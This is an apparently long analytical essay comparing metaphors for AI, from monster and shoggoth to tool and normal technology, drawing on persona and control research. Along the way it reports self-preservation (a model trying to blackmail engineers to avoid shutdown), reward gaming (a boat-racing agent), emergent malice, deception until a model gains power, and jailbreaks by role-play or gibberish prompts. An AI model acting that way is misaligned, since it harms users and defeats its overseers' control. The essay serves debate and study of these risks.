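The comparison to a demon fails because a demon exists before anyone summons it and is malicious from the start. Engineers build an AI system, choose what it learns from and can test smaller versions first. An AI system can also misbehave without malice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, recalls a program that he and his colleagues at OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. The boat never finished the race because the program's goal was a high score, so it kept circling, hitting the same high-scoring targets and setting itself on fire.

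In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he gave at a conference in Berkeley and published in October 2025, Clark (2025) remembers being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom. When he turned on the light, he saw only a lampshade or clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

Clark's main reason is that developers grow these systems more than they design them, and cannot fully explain or predict the result. He adds that his argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are self-aware. But then calling them creatures goes further than his argument requires. The weather is also complex and hard to predict, and few people would call a storm a creature. His contrast leaves out a third possibility, a complicated and unpredictable machine, which would justify much of his fear.

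It would also justify his policies. Clark wants the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their platforms for harm to mental health and to children, and publish details about misaligned systems. Governments could require similar disclosures about a medicine without believing that the medicine was alive.

David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was using fear-mongering to capture regulators, which in his view damaged start-ups. Anthropic may well gain from rules that smaller competitors struggle to afford, but this doesn't show that Clark is wrong about the technology. The disclosures Clark proposed would also apply to Anthropic. Clark had also questioned his opponents' motives, saying that some people spend tremendous amounts of money to convince the public that AI is just a tool.

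Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compares AI to a tiger cub. In a 2025 CBS interview, reported in Nolan's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he said that a cub's owner should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess", and wanted the public to press governments for serious regulation.

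Hinton introduced the tiger cub as the best way to understand the situation "emotionally", so he wasn't offering it as evidence. But the comparison still implies that good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave, a worry that a safety test of today's model cannot fully answer.

However, we know what a tiger cub becomes because we have seen adult tigers, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligent AI. A cub also grows whether or not its owner likes it, while companies decide to train each larger model. The image exaggerates the danger in these respects. But it also understates the danger, because a zookeeper is more intelligent than a grown tiger and can keep it behind a fence.

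### Alien minds

When people call AI an alien mind, they usually mean that its goals or ways of thinking may be unlike ours, not that it is hostile. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known argument for this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training rewards behaviour and gives developers little control over the goals a system develops. Evolution, for example, favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people invented contraception. A superintelligent system could likewise pursue aims that nobody intended, and kill people because they were in the way. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban on building superintelligent systems.

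Hinton has also used the alien image. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarises an interview in which he argued that current models already behave in worrying ways, such as trying to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down.

Unlike an alien from another planet, which would share no history with us, a language model learns from a vast amount of human writing. According to Anthropic, human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and its researchers wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives examples of such behaviour, including Claude writing about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar and an OpenAI model claiming to have run code on its own MacBook.

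Defenders of the alien image can reply that human-sounding text may come from an inhuman process. Models that are good at mathematics have ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9, and some strings of gibberish make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues think these are failed attempts to imitate a human-like character. An author who believes water boils at 50°C will write characters who make the same mistake, without meaning to make them strange.

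This explanation could account for almost any odd behaviour, which makes it hard to test. Marks and colleagues say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a hidden message, would count against their view. But they accept that it is often difficult to tell whether a given behaviour supports it.

### The shoggoth and its mask

The shoggoth combines the monster and the alien. In H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), an ancient race in Antarctica breeds shoggoths as slaves. They are masses of jelly that can form whatever organs a task requires, and their masters control them by hypnotic suggestion. Over time the shoggoths develop wills of their own, imitate their masters' organs of speech, and rebel, but the masters win the war and tame them again.

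Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, trace the link with AI to 2015, when a Google program produced pictures of slug-like animals covered in eyes. A Reddit user asked whether it had created a shoggoth. At that stage the word described a picture made by AI. It came to describe AI itself at the end of 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, when a Twitter user called TetraspaceWest drew two tentacled creatures in Microsoft Paint. (Know Your Meme dates the drawing to 30 December and Goujon and Ricci to the 31st, probably because of time zones.)

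One creature was labelled GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The other was labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF" and wore a small smiling mask. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The drawing was a reply to a post saying that humans had modified GPT-3 because they couldn't accept the truth about it.

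Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* reports that in February 2023 another user, anthrupad, turned the joke into a diagram of the training process. The creature now stood for the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. A human face stood for training on example answers, and the smiley for RLHF.

The picture makes three claims that researchers can test, at least in principle:

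- The assistant's manner is a thin layer, which comes off easily.
- What lies underneath is unlike that manner.
- Whatever lies underneath has goals of its own, and wears the mask to serve them.

The horror of the image is separate from the first claim, which a masked crowd of ordinary people would illustrate just as well without frightening anyone. TetraspaceWest described the creature as an incomprehensible horror, and the tentacles and eyes convey that feeling without adding any evidence that it is warranted.

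Some critics object to the feeling the shoggoth evokes. The historian Burton (2024) links its octopus-like form to the imagery of empire, and attributes its popularity to the octopus's reputation as an otherworldly intelligence whose tentacles can master vast territory. Goujon and Ricci describe a "shoggoth girlfriend" version, which portrays women as manipulative behind a mask of sympathy. They explain that the original is useful because people who disagree about what language models are can agree that they don't understand the models. The original's mask is also a fair warning, since a chatbot's politeness is weak evidence of how it will behave in other circumstances.

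Another objection is that there may be nobody behind the mask. In March 2023, a user of the forum LessWrong asked why people assumed that a model had a real identity instead of being "masks all the way down". The writer Gwern replied that masks don't compute, so something underneath must be doing the acting. Both could be right, because whatever produces the characters could do so without wanting anything itself.

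### Is an assistant's persona only a mask?

The first stage of training produces a base model, which can continue almost any document in almost anyone's voice. Later stages, called post-training, teach it to answer as one helpful character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training mostly selects and refines a character the base model could already play, a view they call the persona selection model.

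They leave open whether anything besides the Assistant character has goals. On the shoggoth view, the underlying model has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. On what they call the operating system view, the model has no goals and runs the Assistant as a computer runs a simulation.

A third possibility is a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. Suppose a company trains a model to be well informed but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. Whenever the Olympics come up, the model could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. This would deceive the user even though no character had lied.

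There is fairly strong evidence that the Assistant's manner is easy to remove. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity as long lists of numbers. The main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the Assistant. The researchers could push a model away from that character by altering the numbers while it wrote. For example, when asked to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen. With the numbers altered, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience.

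Users can move a model away from the Assistant character without access to its internals. When prompts told the three models to play a harmful character, they gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers asked the questions alone. Conversations with an emotionally vulnerable user, or about the AI's own nature, also tended to move the models away from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to it. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than these three, and may stay in character more or less reliably.

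The model beneath the Assistant looks less alien than the shoggoth drawing suggests. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant, the models wrote more often in the voice of helpful people, such as therapists and consultants. The Assistant therefore seems to derive from human characters that the models had learned about before post-training. When the researchers steered post-trained models far in the opposite direction, two of them began to write mystical, theatrical prose. People have also written a great deal of mystical prose, so this needn't be a sign of something alien.

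Research on models that turn malicious supports the same conclusion. A model trained on insecure computer code may start to express a desire to harm humans. Marks and colleagues explain this as a change of character rather than a mask slipping. Someone who secretly puts flaws in code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the model begins to play a malicious person.

Two findings support them. The wider malice does not appear if the training examples show a user asking for insecure code. Researchers at OpenAI also found that a pattern of internal activity that drives the malice occurs when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper, discusses this research as evidence of a second privileged persona alongside the Assistant. This persona is usually described as "evil", which is still worrying, but an evil human character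 is easier to recognise than an alien.

If the Assistant were only a mask, we might expect the model underneath to treat its own lines like anyone else's. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether it does by measuring a model's uncertainty about the next word, or entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives to each possible word $v$. If it is torn equally between two words, H is 0.69. If it is 99% sure of one of them, H is about 0.06.

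The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B answers to the same 20 prompts, written by itself and by four other models. Its predictions of what came next were markedly more certain when the text was its own. The other four models were also most certain with their own text, but the base version of Llama was about as certain with the post-trained version's text as with other models' text.

G. and Lindsey also followed the model OLMo 3 through post-training. After the first stage, it favoured its own text only when the text was marked as the Assistant's, but after the next it did so without the label. Post-training therefore seems to change more of the model than anthrupad's drawing suggests, in which the creature gains another face but otherwise stays the same. The result doesn't rule out hidden goals, since a shoggoth could presumably recognise its own text too. G. and Lindsey also found almost no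 effect in the smallest models they tested.

The Assistant also differs from the other characters a model can play. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama write one-sentence news summaries as 22 characters and then asked it whether it had written them. When Llama answered as the Assistant, it gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 that it had written the pirate's.

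When the model answered as a distinctive character, such as a dragon, its claims depended on how much more predictable the text was under the dragon persona than under the Assistant persona. G. also tried 22 other characters as the point of comparison. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was among the three best points of comparison. This is correlational evidence from one model, but *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models' internal activity. Much of the activity associated with the Assistant remained when models played the paper's four role-play characters, but not when they wrote stories. In role-play, then, the Assistant may be more like an actor wearing the character as a mask.

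There is much less evidence about whether anything beneath the Assistant has goals of its own. Outside a chat, post-trained models mostly behave like base models. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because a creature with its own goals would presumably have them outside chats too.

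But they describe an exception. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a probability puzzle, which Claude likes, and planning to poison a city's water, which it does not. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to complete it. It chose the side that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The base model typically gave each side about half the probability.

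The Assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote even though it was not writing as the Assistant. People who favour the shoggoth view can say that the underlying model has acquired those preferences, while those who favour the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have carried over into other text. Marks and colleagues think observations like these do little to decide between the two views.

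*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) points out that, if the persona selection model is right, a base model should already contain all the ingredients of the Assistant. One comparison cited by Marks and colleagues found that under 1% of a post-trained model's internal features were new. The true share could be higher, because current tools may be worse at interpreting new features than old ones. Much of this research comes from a small group of researchers. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, for example, co-wrote the persona selection paper, the Assistant Axis paper and the study of self-recognition.

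The answer could also change as training changes. Neural networks have learned superhuman chess and Go without human examples, so training can create goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from human characters. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training might produce such behaviour in language models. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more pessimistic about relying on human-like characters to keep a superintelligence safe, and doubts that anyone knows how to make an AI learn and grow as humans do.

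### AI as a child to raise

The idea that an AI could learn and grow like a human is much older than chatbots. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing suggested that engineers build a machine that simulates a child's mind and then educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. He saw some practical difficulties, such as other children making fun of the machine at school.

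Comparing AI to a child implies that its character depends partly on its upbringing, whereas a tiger cub will become a tiger however kindly its owner treats it. The comparison therefore suggests that developers are responsible for what a system learns and should give it more freedom as it proves trustworthy. Marks and colleagues use it to explain why context matters in training. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, while one praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. In the same way, a model that writes insecure code on request learns to follow instructions rather than to be malicious.

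They also recommend giving AI systems good role models, because fiction contains many murderous robots. In a 2026 study they cite, adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI to the text a model first learned from made the resulting assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse.

But upbringing works on children partly because they are born with evolved capacities for attachment and empathy. A language model may learn to describe those feelings without having anything that plays the same role. Parents also can't copy a child a million times, edit its memories or sell its labour by the hour. Childhood normally ends in independence, so comparing AI to a child implies that human control of AI should eventually end too, which is one of the main points in dispute. The comparison may also make people too forgiving, since we tend to excuse a child's mistakes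 more readily than a company's faulty product.

Hinton has since reversed the roles, making humans the child. In August 2025, Fortune reported his proposal to give AI maternal instincts so that it would look after people even after it had become more intelligent than they are. Unlike the tiger cub metaphor, this one draws on a familiar case in which the stronger party protects the weaker one. But evolution gave mothers those instincts, and nobody yet knows how to build them into a machine.

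## What do "tool", "stochastic parrot", "cultural technology" and "normal technology" claim?

The monster, the alien and the child all present AI as a being that acts on its own account. Four other descriptions reject that picture and put something else in its place:

| Description | Kind of claim | What AI is instead of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A metaphor for some speakers, a classification for others | Something that a person uses |
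| Stochastic parrot | A metaphor that sums up an argument about language | A program that produces fluent text without meaning anything by it |
| Cultural technology | A classification | A way for people to draw on what others know, like a library |
| Normal technology | A classification, a forecast and a recommendation | An invention that spreads slowly and stays under human control, like electricity |

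How a claim about AI can be refuted depends on whether it is a classification, a forecast or a metaphor. A classification is wrong if AI lacks the features that define the class, and a forecast is wrong if events turn out differently. A metaphor is harder to refute because its defenders can say they never meant the part of the comparison that doesn't fit.

### The argument behind the parrot

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Much of the paper is about the problems with ever larger language models, such as their energy use and the prejudice in their training data. Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase because they thought researchers and the public were mistaking fluent text for understanding.

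Bender and colleagues start from the idea that a language pairs forms with meanings. The form of the word "dog" is its letters or its sound, and its meaning is what people use it to convey. A language model learns by predicting words in a vast amount of text, so it encounters only forms. They conclude that it has no access to meaning and that it strings words together based on how likely they are to occur together. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They attribute models' high scores on tests of understanding to accidental clues in the questions, which other researchers had exposed by removing them.

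Readers then supply the meaning that the model lacks. When we read, we form an idea of what the writer believes and wants to tell us. According to Bender and colleagues, we do the same with a model's output, although nobody meant anything by it, and so we trust it too much. They describe a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning", as "attack them". They also feared that extremists would use models to fill message boards with imaginary sympathisers. A more capable model would make that easier, so this concern doesn't depend on models performing badly.

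The argument's weakest step is the inference that a model trained only on forms has no access to meaning. Text contains traces of the world it describes, and someone who read a million railway timetables could work out roughly where the stations are without visiting any of them. Bender and colleagues' claim that a model's text is not grounded in any model of the world is about what happens inside the system, so the training method alone can't settle it. Training has also changed since 2021, and the ratings people give in RLHF depend partly on what a model's answers mean.

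### What a proof of the Riemann hypothesis says about parrots

Many people now use "stochastic parrot" to say that language models can't do anything new or difficult. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern behind the prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the news in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Readers who took the phrase as a denial of ability accused him of belittling the systems, and he had to explain that the title was ironic.

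The proof consisted of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, independent mathematicians confirmed with several checking programs that all the steps were valid, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*. How much this matters for the parrot depends on which claim someone is making:

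| Claim about language models | What the proof shows |
|---|---|
| They can only repeat or reshuffle what people have written | The claim is false, since nobody had written a proof |
| They succeed only where handling forms is enough | The claim may be true, but it rules out much less than it seemed to |
| They don't intend to communicate anything | The proof has little bearing on this |
| Nobody answers for the truth of what they write | The proof makes the problem more vivid |

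In 2021, Bender and colleagues described models as stitching sequences together "haphazardly", but one invalid step would have made the Riemann proof fail. Accidental clues can't explain the success either, because there was no known answer for a clue to reveal. A defender of their argument can point out that Lean checks each step by rules that ignore what the symbols stand for, and argue that even this proof is a manipulation of forms. But if a system can get this far with forms alone, we can infer little about what it can do from the absence of meaning.

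Some mathematicians and philosophers were unhappy with the proof for other reasons. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objected that no human could reasonably claim to be responsible for it or to understand it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to reserve the word "proof" for something that gives people insight. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, hopes the result will change the minds of those who think AI is only autocompleting, but also quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

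These objections are about what people gain from the proof, and the theorem is proved even if they are right. They are closer to the original paper than the taunt that models can't do mathematics. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues propose testing whether a system has communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the system's output.

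### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans accept that large models are powerful but call the debate about them as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They classify the models as a new kind of cultural and social technology, which lets people use information that other people have accumulated.

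In a blog post, Shalizi (2025) calls a technology cultural if it changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, as writing, printing and sound recording did. Ideas can't pass directly between minds, so they have to take some external form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. Shalizi thinks language models also change how ideas are passed on, and calls them a new form of information retrieval rather than minds.

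The social side of the comparison is less obvious. The article's central passage, quoted in Pixel Envy's *‘Large A.I. Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies’*, likens models to markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies as well as to writing and print. All of these condense what many people know into something that others can act on. If frost destroys Brazil's coffee harvest, the price of coffee rises, and a café owner in Oslo buys less without having heard about the frost. A tax office reduces each household to a few boxes on a form, so an official who has never met the family can work out what it owes. A language model condenses a great deal of writing into a system that answers questions, so a person who asks about frost damage can benefit from agronomists' work without reading it.

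The comparison also suggests what can go wrong. A form may have no box for an unusual family, and a price carries no information about people who can't afford to buy. We would likewise ask whose knowledge a language model leaves out, who controls it and who profits from it, but we wouldn't need to ask what it wants.

One objection is that companies now connect models to other software and give them goals, so that, unlike a library, they can book a flight or attack a computer network. Farrell and Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), still hold that it is a category mistake to see large models as early versions of agents with their own motives. They expect AI to matter as another stage in a long industrial revolution. Their position is easier to defend for a model on its own than for a system that uses the model to carry out a plan over several days.

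Their own examples also weaken the contrast between social technologies and agents. Bureaucracies tax people, deport them and go to war, sometimes for aims that few of their staff share. If a large model resembles a bureaucracy, it could be dangerous without having a mind. The classification is therefore a reason not to look for human motives in AI, but it doesn't show that AI will stay under control.

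The comparison with retrieval now looks weaker than the one with markets. Alpöge and Claude couldn't have retrieved a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because no one had one. Markets produce information that no participant had beforehand, such as the price at which supply meets demand, so a social technology can create something new.

Farrell also appealed to the mood of the industry. He observed in August 2025 that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had begun to play down artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can (quoted in New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies*, 2025). But what executives emphasise is weak evidence about the technology, and others in the industry were soon predicting that AI would take over AI research.

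### What is normal about normal technology?

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that gives the most detailed alternative to the picture of AI as an agent. They use the phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

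Their forecast rests on the difference between inventing a method and putting it to use. Companies have to turn a new model into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after redesigning their buildings and work around production lines.

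Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, partly because it took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes could do serious harm. They also warn that the number of users can exaggerate how much AI is used. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for at most 3.5% of their working hours.

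Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about control because they separate what a system can do from the power people give it. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain power, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power. A bank, for example, could let its AI system read accounts but not move money, require a clerk to approve unusual decisions, and automatically halt everything when too many transactions fail. Engineers have long used such methods, and the two researchers predict that people will spend more and more of their work supervising AI.

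"AI as Normal Technology" considers catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It argues that a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly would never be given a more important job. It also cites the video-game boat that Clark saw driving in circles as an example of a design that would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

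This argument works for clumsy systems but is less convincing for a system that behaves well until it has power, which is the worry behind Hinton's tiger cub. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem". They say developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception and rely on several layers of defence. Even if deception is an engineering problem, it is not yet known whether these methods will keep up with more capable systems.

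### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm when something goes wrong. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that restrict who can have powerful AI, such as requiring a licence to build it or banning models that anyone can download.

Phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up their passwords, shows why. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. Making the model refuse would block legitimate uses and stop few determined criminals, whereas spam filters and better browsers protect people whoever wrote the message. Restrictions can also make everyone depend on a few companies' models, so the whole defence fails at once if one of them has a flaw or leaks.

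Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the right policy depends on which view of AI is correct. If AI is a normal technology, making it widely available helps hospitals and small firms defend themselves and keeps a few companies from becoming too powerful. But if superintelligence is possible, making AI widely available could release a system that nobody can stop. They recommend promoting openness cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Other measures, such as whistleblower protections and early warning systems, make sense under either view.

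Critics have also objected to the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan seems to expect something like AGI within a few decades, which would not be normal in the ordinary sense. An article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, calls the label a good catchphrase but predicts that people will misinterpret it. From the opposite side, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) treats the word choice as rhetoric.

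Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" to signal their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception. They called their thesis almost a tautology and said that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it.

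By this standard, the Riemann proof is not evidence against them, because it shows what AI can do, not how fast society changes. This position is consistent, but it leaves fewer ways to find out whether they are wrong. The best tests are the original essay's specific predictions that AI will spread slowly in high-stakes work and will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

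### Attackers don't wait for adoption

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for moving from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI is like earlier technologies. The effects could be gradual at first and still come from a technology unlike electricity. The essay nevertheless suggests that their policy conclusions may be right, because a country facing an abnormal technology has even more reason to strengthen its defences quickly.

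The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of the argument. In May 2026, he thought American growth, unemployment and wages looked as one would expect with a normal technology. But in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) concluded that AI's risks are not normal. New abilities emerge that even the developers did not foresee, and some could help people attack computer networks or make biological weapons. He believes this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

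Kapoor and Narayanan replied in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. They argue that the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Programs that find security flaws faster than any human have been free to download for years, and defenders have benefited from them because they know their own systems better than attackers do.

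"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that restrictions would only briefly delay the spread of dangerous abilities. Governments can limit nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to make, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Preventing the spread would therefore require increasingly strict control over what people may publish.

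They acknowledge a weakness in their case for resilience. It requires many agencies, companies and local authorities to act, and the American government has so far done little. They also admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. If defences take years to build and new abilities spread in months, even a short delay could be valuable. They do accept testing before release as a way to give defenders time.

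Autonomous agents raise concerns about control as well as misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that agents are less reliable than their best performances suggest. If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and few businesses would let it work alone. Narayanan and Kapoor helped write a paper that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Unreliability slows adoption by careful organisations, but it hinders criminals less because they can try again.

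### Could AI research escape the speed limits?

A stronger objection is that AI may soon do AI research. If each generation of systems helps to build a better one, progress could accelerate far more than it ever did with electricity. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, expects machines to automate all of AI research and compares this to crossing a Rubicon into a future that is almost impossible to forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that systems able to build their successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that AI will expand each leading company's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

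Narayanan and Kapoor wrote little about this possibility in 2025. They thought that researchers were far from achieving it, and that it would not produce superintelligence anyway, because a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as the wait for drug trial results.

By 2026 they were testing the idea. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, one paper to each agent. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using AI models, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

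The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half the money. When automated reviewers criticised a draft, they added caveats instead of changing the research. Another run with a different model and software had nearly all the same problems.

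Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kirgis and colleagues already planned to repeat it with newer models, so the result could soon be out of date. The result is reasonable evidence of what agents could do in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence of a lasting limit.

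In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new organisation to study these questions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now say they take self-improving AI seriously and expect abilities to keep growing quickly. But they see a widening gap between tasks whose results a computer can check, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks, where it has not. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

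The Riemann proof, which Alpöge announced ten days later, fits this distinction because Lean can check a proof automatically. It also shows how much a system can achieve on checkable tasks. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, argued that the same methods should work for anything people can test, including making better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but was made by a process that may lead to one.

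The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much of AI research a computer can check. It can check much of the work, such as making a program train faster, and Kirgis and colleagues cite several cases in which agents beat human experts at such tasks. But choosing a good question or recognising a dead end is harder to score.

The argument from slow adoption also has a gap. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff before it can rely on a new system, while an AI company can start using its own model the day it is ready. So adoption may be fastest in the one industry where it could speed up everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor can still reply that the results won't transform the economy until hospitals and factories adopt them. That reply is less reassuring about loss of control, which could begin inside the AI company.

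### Who controls a tool, and who is to blame?

Narayanan and Kapoor also call AI a tool that we "can and should" remain in control of. The phrase combines a claim about the technology, that people can control it, with a goal that they might fail to reach. People can control a hammer without a policy, so if controlling AI takes audits, monitoring and automatic stops, AI is a tool only in a looser sense.

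Calling AI a "tool" also suggests that its user is to blame for any harm. If a carpenter breaks a window with a hammer, we expect the carpenter to pay for it, not the hammer's maker. In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan object that restrictions would burden companies "that build tools that could, in principle, be misused", when the harm comes from malicious users. Much of the force of this objection depends on the word "tools". A company that sold a system able to plan and carry out a burglary on request would look more responsible for the burglary than one that sold crowbars, even if both had only supplied what the burglar used.

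Calling something a tool doesn't always excuse its maker. If a power saw has no guard and injures a careful user, people blame the manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise assign the main responsibility for accidents to the companies that develop and deploy AI. So saying that AI is just a tool doesn't settle whether the product or its use is at fault, or who should pay for the harm.

The question is harder when a system chooses its own steps. Imagine that a bank clerk tells an AI system to reduce fraud, and it freezes the accounts of 5,000 innocent customers. The clerk gave a sensible instruction, the bank decided to rely on the system, and another company trained it. The image of a tool encourages us to look for a careless user, and here there may not be one. Calling the system an agent has the opposite fault, because it can make the system itself seem to be the culprit and let both companies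 off. (Whether such words change what an audience believes is a separate question, which researchers have tested with, among other things, a video that presents AI as a tool.)

The Association for Human Mathematics uses a word close to "tool" to blame the maker. It calls programs that investigate deep mathematical questions "instruments of power" and says the power belongs to the companies that control them. It also complains that the companies' way of producing proofs seems designed to excuse humans from responsibility. McBurnett quotes Alpöge, the user in this case, as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He could publish the proof and have other programs check it, but he couldn't vouch for it as a mathematician normally would, by having followed every step.

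## Does describing AI as a machine, a tool or a companion change what people believe about it?

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI as a machine, a tool or a companion changes what an audience believes about it. They made three short videos about large language models and, in November 2024, randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one or none. The participants had no background in computing and rated their own knowledge of AI as basic at best.

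All three videos lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, a similar introduction and conclusion, and a passage on how models learn from text. The machine video explained how a model predicts one word after another. The tool video listed uses, such as summarising a document, and gave advice on asking specific questions. The companion video presented models as friends who could help lonely people.

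The three versions follow a distinction drawn by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can explain a chess computer's move by its circuits, by what its programmers built it to do, or by saying that it wants to protect its queen.

### Does a companion seem to have a mind?

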